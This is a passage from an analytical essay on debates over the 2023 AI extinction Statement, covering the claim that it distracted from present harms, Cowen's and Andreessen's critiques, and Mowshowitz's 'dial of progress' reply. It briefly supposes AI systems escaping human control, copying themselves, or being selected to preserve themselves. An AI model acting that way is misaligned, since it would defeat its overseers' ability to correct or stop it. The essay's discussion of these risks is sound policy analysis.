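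This is a fair test, but he didn't apply it to Shavit's list item by item. Reporting passes easily, because a government can't restrict training runs it doesn't know about. Liability is weaker, since nobody can sue after an extinction, though a company that has to pay for smaller accidents has a reason to prevent them. Audits could help with both present harms and extinction risk. An essay in TIME points out that auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and suggests that they could also catch systems that escape human control or copy themselves. Auditors would need to know what to look for, and someone would need the power to stop a release.

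A week later Mowshowitz did apply this kind of scrutiny to a policy proposal from Anthropic. He called the company's request for assessments light enough not to undermine competitiveness a "huge red flag." He also noted that a developer whose model crossed a danger threshold would have to determine suitable safeguards, but apparently would not have to bring the model back below the threshold. Critics focused on bias or fraud could object to a weak audit for the same reasons, so on this point his demands would have strengthened the coalition's program.

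CAIS was already moving toward the coalition-builders' position. Its three follow-up proposals called for legal liability, for regulators to examine how companies develop general-purpose models, including their training data, and for people to be able to override automated decisions. Mowshowitz complained that the list lacked the most valuable moves against extinction and was aimed more at "mundane harms." He was largely right. CAIS did give safety reasons for each proposal, for example that human oversight could help people detect and disable hazardous systems, but none of the three would limit how powerful a system a company may build. However, the list counts against the distraction objection, because CAIS was using the attention it had won to promote measures against bias, misinformation and the unpaid use of copyrighted work.

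Robin Hanson had the opposite worry, that regulation would neglect the biggest issues, by which he meant extinction and AI taking most jobs. From what he had heard of the regulatory efforts behind the scenes, he was confident that less than 20% of their "energy, attention, & political capital" would go to those issues. He concluded that most of his followers would not support the efforts. Mowshowitz answered that he judged a proposal by its results. If most of the effort went elsewhere, he wanted to know whether the other measures did net good or harm, and whether the important one had passed. He would not reject a helpful proposal because most of it addressed other issues, though he could imagine regulation that was worse than none.

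The same standard works against the Statement's critics. Extinction could take up half of every AI hearing without hurting anyone if lawmakers still passed good rules on fraud and bias. To support their objection, the critics need evidence that talk of extinction reduced the concern, laws or money devoted to present harms.

### Whether one concern displaces the other

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered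 their hypotheses in advance.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, on either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

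The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. The adjusted P value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
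| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made people worry less about anything else. One result points toward distraction: in the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after adjustment. The third study found no such drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42 points.

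In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They also rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is surprising because one of them would kill everyone. Some participants may not have taken the existential outcomes literally, just as Eth had complained that people don't take the word "extinction" literally.

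The experiments' control group had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the studies measured only the effect of five more headlines. Participants could also rate every harm a ten, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. A survey of the public can't show how they divide either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

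Critics have continued to raise this objection. An article in *Scientific American* accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention toward imaginary scenarios. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken AI governance.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, looked for this effect in legislation and found little sign of it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Statement, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk. These cases refute the claim that politicians dropped present harms, but politicians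 may still have given those harms less time than they otherwise would have. Legislators had already spent months on Senate Bill 1047 before Newsom vetoed it.

Mowshowitz's reports from Washington also count against the objection. On 22 June, three weeks after the Statement, he found "zero indication anywhere" that extinction would feature in the Senate majority leader's push for AI laws. He feared the opposite problem, that Congress would restrict useful products and do nothing about the larger danger.

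The critics have a better example in Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That division of labor is sensible if the others do their part, but the summit still spent most of its discussion of risk on one side's concerns. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

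Experts have not converged on extinction as their main concern either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. However, the five-year horizon favors nearer dangers, and specialists may not work on the risks they name.

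Early funding figures show no collapse in support for work on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the Statement. Nobody knows what the same groups would have received without it.

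## The objection that the statement was a political mistake

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, accepted that the signers seemed sincere but thought they had blundered. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from early June 2023, he predicted that the Statement would bring more backlash than agreement. He wrote almost entirely about how security officials, Congress and the public would receive it, and very little about whether it was true.

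In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz reported Cowen's view that the Statement was "a mistake from all points of view except perhaps that of the accelerationist," someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He found the arguments "bizarre" and couldn't make sense of them. He had written detailed replies to Cowen and to a new essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, but deleted them after deciding that replying missed the point. He promised to explain the following week why two thinkers he respected were arguing so badly.

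Mowshowitz asked a few rhetorical questions instead of offering a rebuttal, and said they answered themselves. One was whether Cowen really thought the current path of AI development carried no extinction risk. Cowen had already written in the column that he did not think it posed such a risk.

### Handing AI to the security establishment

Cowen argued that the more people say "extinction," the more likely national security officials are to take control of AI from ordinary regulators. Those officials' priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. Security experts doubt that anyone would monitor and punish China or Russia for breaking an international agreement, so when they hear that AI could be immensely powerful, they conclude that American AI must always be superior. Cowen agreed with them about American dominance, which he observed is a reason to speed up research, so he partly wanted the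 outcome he was warning the signers about.

Officials who hear only that AI is powerful will want more of it. Mowshowitz had a good reply available, which is that extinction would not spare the country that built the system. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made this point when he signed a later statement, saying that neither side "wins" by building something vastly smarter than itself that it can't control.

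A simple calculation shows why this matters for an agreement. Suppose that each of two rival governments values getting ahead at 5 points and counts extinction as a loss of 100, and that racing carries a probability *p* of extinction. If the other side has stopped, racing alone is worth

5 − 100*p*.

At *p* = 1% the result is +4, so each side wants to cheat. At 10% it is −5, so each side would rather stop as long as the other does too. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why officials who believe the risk is substantial need less pressure from sanctions to comply. They mainly need to know that the rival has stopped. This reply doesn't resolve Cowen's doubt about monitoring, because a government that stops alone loses its lead and still faces the danger from its rival's system.

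American policy since then looks much like what Cowen expected. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding the American lead. In September 2026 the president signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the occasion the start of "the era of super intelligence." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Truthdig's opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that the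 administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American primacy as a matter of national security.

Cowen was right that ordinary regulators would lose influence, but much of it went to private companies. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), Washington increasingly depends on these firms to assess and control powerful AI systems. It has also begun a dialogue with China, which fits poorly with Cowen's picture of a security establishment that sees no use in talking.

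It's also doubtful that the word "extinction" caused any of this. On its website, the administration justifies the race by the chance to set global standards and by economic and security benefits, reasons that would hold if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Britain first responded to the warning with diplomacy. Mowshowitz reported that Rishi Sunak was considering a global AI watchdog in London and was about to propose an international summit to the Americans. National ambition also played a part, since an adviser said that Sunak had chosen AI over semiconductors and space from a list of technologies in which Britain might lead on standards.

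### Why the signers don't stop

Cowen expected ordinary people to ask why the signers who build AI didn't quit if they were so concerned. Energy Daily quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had not signed, calling this "a pretty fair question to ask." Cowen thought there was a legitimate answer, that someone less responsible might take over. But he wrote that in politics "if you are explaining, you are losing," and he didn't expect the answer to persuade anyone.

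Mowshowitz replied that such people "started for that very reason": they entered the field because they feared what others might build. He also cited Daniel Eth's list of other motives. Eth suggested that some researchers hope to make AI safer or reap its benefits, while others think human-level AI is too far off for their work to do harm now. Others think that science shouldn't stop just because it might kill everyone, and a few think that creating such an AI would be worth human extinction, a view Mowshowitz said he had documented. Mowshowitz also mentioned money, career, and the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

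Each researcher may be right that someone else would do the work if they quit, but that doesn't excuse all of them together. If 1,000 people could each be replaced within a month, no single resignation would slow the project, but it would stop if all 1,000 resigned and nobody took their places. The list of motives doesn't help the signers politically, because giving several of them would be worse than having no answer. Cowen's prediction about how the argument would be received is consistent with everything Mowshowitz wrote.

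Mike Solana, the writer who thought most signers were pretending, also asked how AI would destroy the world and when, what governments should do about it, and what good declaring it a priority would do if China ignored American open letters. Mowshowitz replied that the signers were trying to convey "one very important sentence of information" and that Solana had answered by calling them liars. He also mocked the idea that people who fear extinction are sincere only if they do everything possible to stop it, including crazy things that wouldn't help.

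The mockery was fair, since critics also faulted people worried about AI for proposing extreme measures. In his June essay, Andreessen treated calls for airstrikes on data centers as a sign of fanaticism, and told readers to judge the people building AI by "their actions, not their words." But Solana's questions about timing and policy were reasonable. Mowshowitz didn't answer them, and said he was more or less done with Solana on the subject of AI.

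Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development on a single Saturday in September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the leading startups could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary.

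Antitrust law may be another obstacle. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit over the alleged coordination, filed within days of the announcement. All this makes it more believable that many insiders would slow down together but won't drop out alone. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because a company risks little by endorsing a joint slowdown if it expects its rivals or the government to prevent it.

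### Car dealers, asteroids and pandemics

Cowen complained that the best-known signers lived mostly on the West Coast, with a cluster in Toronto and a few in Britain, and that the Midwest and South were hardly represented. He imagined a congressional chief of staff asking where the community bankers and car dealership owners were, and warned that someone who knew only the list might take AI safety for a left-wing project. Mowshowitz thought this absurd, and was still asking "Red state car dealers district by district?" in the comments on his Substack.

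A car dealer's signature would indeed be no evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and CAIS wanted to show what experts thought. But the point was better advice about Congress than Mowshowitz allowed. In the same roundup, he quoted Arvind Narayanan, who said that regulatory capture had made car dealers richer than ever despite the internet. Mowshowitz also predicted that support for AI regulation would lean Democratic. He wanted to keep the issue nonpartisan but admitted he wasn't sure how, and recruiting signers from conservative districts was one way to try.

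The Future of Life Institute did recruit more widely for its statement of 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signers included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two evangelical leaders (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter stressed that they came from both the left and the right. Cowen's imaginary chief of staff could not have looked at this list and mistaken the cause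 for a left-wing one.

Cowen also objected that the 2023 statement came with no recommendations, perhaps because the signers could agree on nothing more. Scientists who saw an asteroid heading for Earth, he wrote, would have specific ideas about deflecting it. They probably would, but only because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody in 2023 understood advanced AI that well, and an astronomer with no plan for deflecting an asteroid should still report it. CAIS also published policy proposals about a week later, although Mowshowitz thought they did little about extinction.

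The 2025 statement did recommend a policy, and it drew a different complaint. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign," because enforcing a worldwide prohibition would take a global body with dangerous powers.

Ball added that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement.

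In his October 2025 post, Mowshowitz defended the statement as a way of creating common knowledge, which doesn't require a finished policy. He denied that the only choices were creating an all-powerful world body and building superintelligence at the first opportunity, and he saw no reason why people couldn't do the gradual, practical work Ball preferred and also state their opposition. This is a sound defense of signing, but it doesn't describe an alternative to those two choices. Daniel Kokotajlo, another signer, conceded that much work remained. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he leads, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized. Cowen's demand for specifics was reasonable, but supporters of the warning took years to meet it.

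Cowen's last complaint was about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The United States was not remotely ready for another pandemic even after more than a million deaths, he wrote, so why "lump your cause in with a political stinker?" Mowshowitz thought the world should do more about pandemics too, but that doesn't address whether the comparison was a good tactic. The comparison with nuclear war is easier to defend. Cowen expected security officials to take charge of AI, and although security officials built nuclear weapons, they also negotiated treaties to limit them and ways to check compliance, which are a precedent for restraint.

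The Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute is an advocacy group that commissioned the questions, and Tegmark overstated the result in saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since people who reject the status quo may still want to win. The poll still suggests more public support than Cowen expected, and the backlash he predicted came from Washington. He also predicted that AI risk would become a commodity, with slogans on T-shirts, and the institute's multimillion-dollar "Protect What's Human" campaign, launched in February 2026, comes fairly close to that.

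### Andreessen's essay and the charge of Bulverism

Andreessen published his essay, "Why AI Will Save the World," in early June 2023 on the website of his investment firm, a16z. Fortune (2023) described it as an attempt to debunk five commonly cited risks of AI. On extinction, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error." He argued that evolution has shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the fear unscientific, and asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous.

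He then turned to motives, suggesting that some AI builders confess guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, that some safety researchers are "paid to be doomers," and that the rest belong to something like an apocalyptic cult.

Mowshowitz called the arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor" and relayed a comment from Paul Crowley, who told the journalist Matthew Yglesias that the right word was Bulverism. C. S. Lewis coined the term for answering an argument by speculating about why someone makes it instead of engaging with it. The charge is only partly fair, because Andreessen wrote that impugning motives "isn't sufficient," gave his two arguments before questioning motives, and said he would not normally question people's motives at all.

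The arguments are weak, though. A chess program isn't alive but still plays to win. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS had also challenged the point about evolution in an article that Mowshowitz discussed in the same roundup. He argued that competition among AI systems could favor those that act selfishly and preserve themselves, even if none began with a survival instinct. Andreessen's demand for a test is stronger, because people who want restrictions should be able to say what evidence would make them less worried. But nobody can wait for a decisive test when the risk is extinction.

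### The dial of progress

Mowshowitz published his promised explanation, "The Dial of Progress," in mid-June. He proposed that Cowen and Andreessen think public debate can't handle nuance and that society has, in effect, a single dial for how freely people may build and invent in every field, from housing and energy to AI. In this view, turning the dial up brings prosperity along with accidents and upheaval, while turning it down brings a kind of safety but eventually ruin.

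On this theory, Cowen and Andreessen might agree that the best policy would be rapid progress with a narrow exception for technologies that could kill everyone, but they would think it unattainable. A campaign for the exception would turn down the dial on all progress, and the resulting rules would favor insiders and restrict useful products without stopping the dangerous ones. A person who believes this will support progress in public, judge arguments by their effect on the dial, and leave any work on extinction risk to private efforts.

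The best evidence for the theory is an exchange from March 2020. Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups volunteer to be infected with Covid under controlled conditions and then be isolated, to reduce total harm. Cowen likened this to the weak lockdown in the Netherlands. When Hanson protested that he had proposed something different, Cowen answered that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent." Mowshowitz thought the pandemic had largely confirmed this, as people argued over whether to do more or less about Covid in general. But policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings did become more discriminating, and he credited people who kept distinguishing sensible precautions from foolish ones.

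Mowshowitz conceded that the dial partly exists, and said that on any practical margin he would turn it up as far as it would go, even with AI included and even though that might get everyone killed. He argued that a prosperous society with room to think would make better decisions about AI, and that people with a future worth protecting would be more willing to make sacrifices for it. But if dangerous AI arrives within a decade, prosperity may not have made anyone wiser by then.

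Mowshowitz offered the other side several trades:

- Both sides would discuss openly how far the one-dial theory is true and what would actually improve the odds of survival.
- The worried would concentrate on persuading labs and officials outside the mainstream debate, and the advocates of progress would support them privately.
- The worried would ask less for a slowdown and more for equal investment in solutions. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested matching every dollar spent on making AI more capable with a dollar spent on making it safe.
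- The worried would campaign for progress in housing, energy, medicine and other fields. In return, people like Cowen would put their effort there too, and decline to discuss extinction in public instead of making bad arguments about it.

One reader pointed out that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without halting everything else, and added that if people can manage only one dial, perhaps they should turn it down before technology becomes too powerful for them. Another observed that most people want superweapons regulated and don't count them as "progress." A third thought Cowen was trying to get people worried about AI to find better talking points. Mowshowitz found that too clever, since Cowen's suggestions made no sense to him as advice. Hanson objected to the essay's description of him as expecting human extinction. He said he expected great change in humanity's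 descendants, and Mowshowitz reworded the passage.

The simplest objection was that Cowen and Andreessen were engaged in motivated reasoning and had reached their conclusions before considering the arguments in detail. Shin (2023) reported Andreessen's own explanation, that the world had gone hysterical over AI and had to be set straight, which is consistent with his believing what he wrote in his essay.

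Mowshowitz's theory is also uncomfortably close to Bulverism, Lewis's term for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. Mowshowitz was kinder than Andreessen, insisting that both men meant well, and he asked to hear if he was wrong. But he had deleted the part that might have shown Cowen's error, and by Lewis's standard he treated Cowen's column worse than Andreessen treated the fear of extinction. The column deserved better, because he could have directly answered its points about the security establishment, the narrow list of signers and the missing plan.

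Cowen has since said that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world" (quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*). Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can find the Statement unwise without a theory of the dial, and has little to gain from most of the trades Mowshowitz offered.
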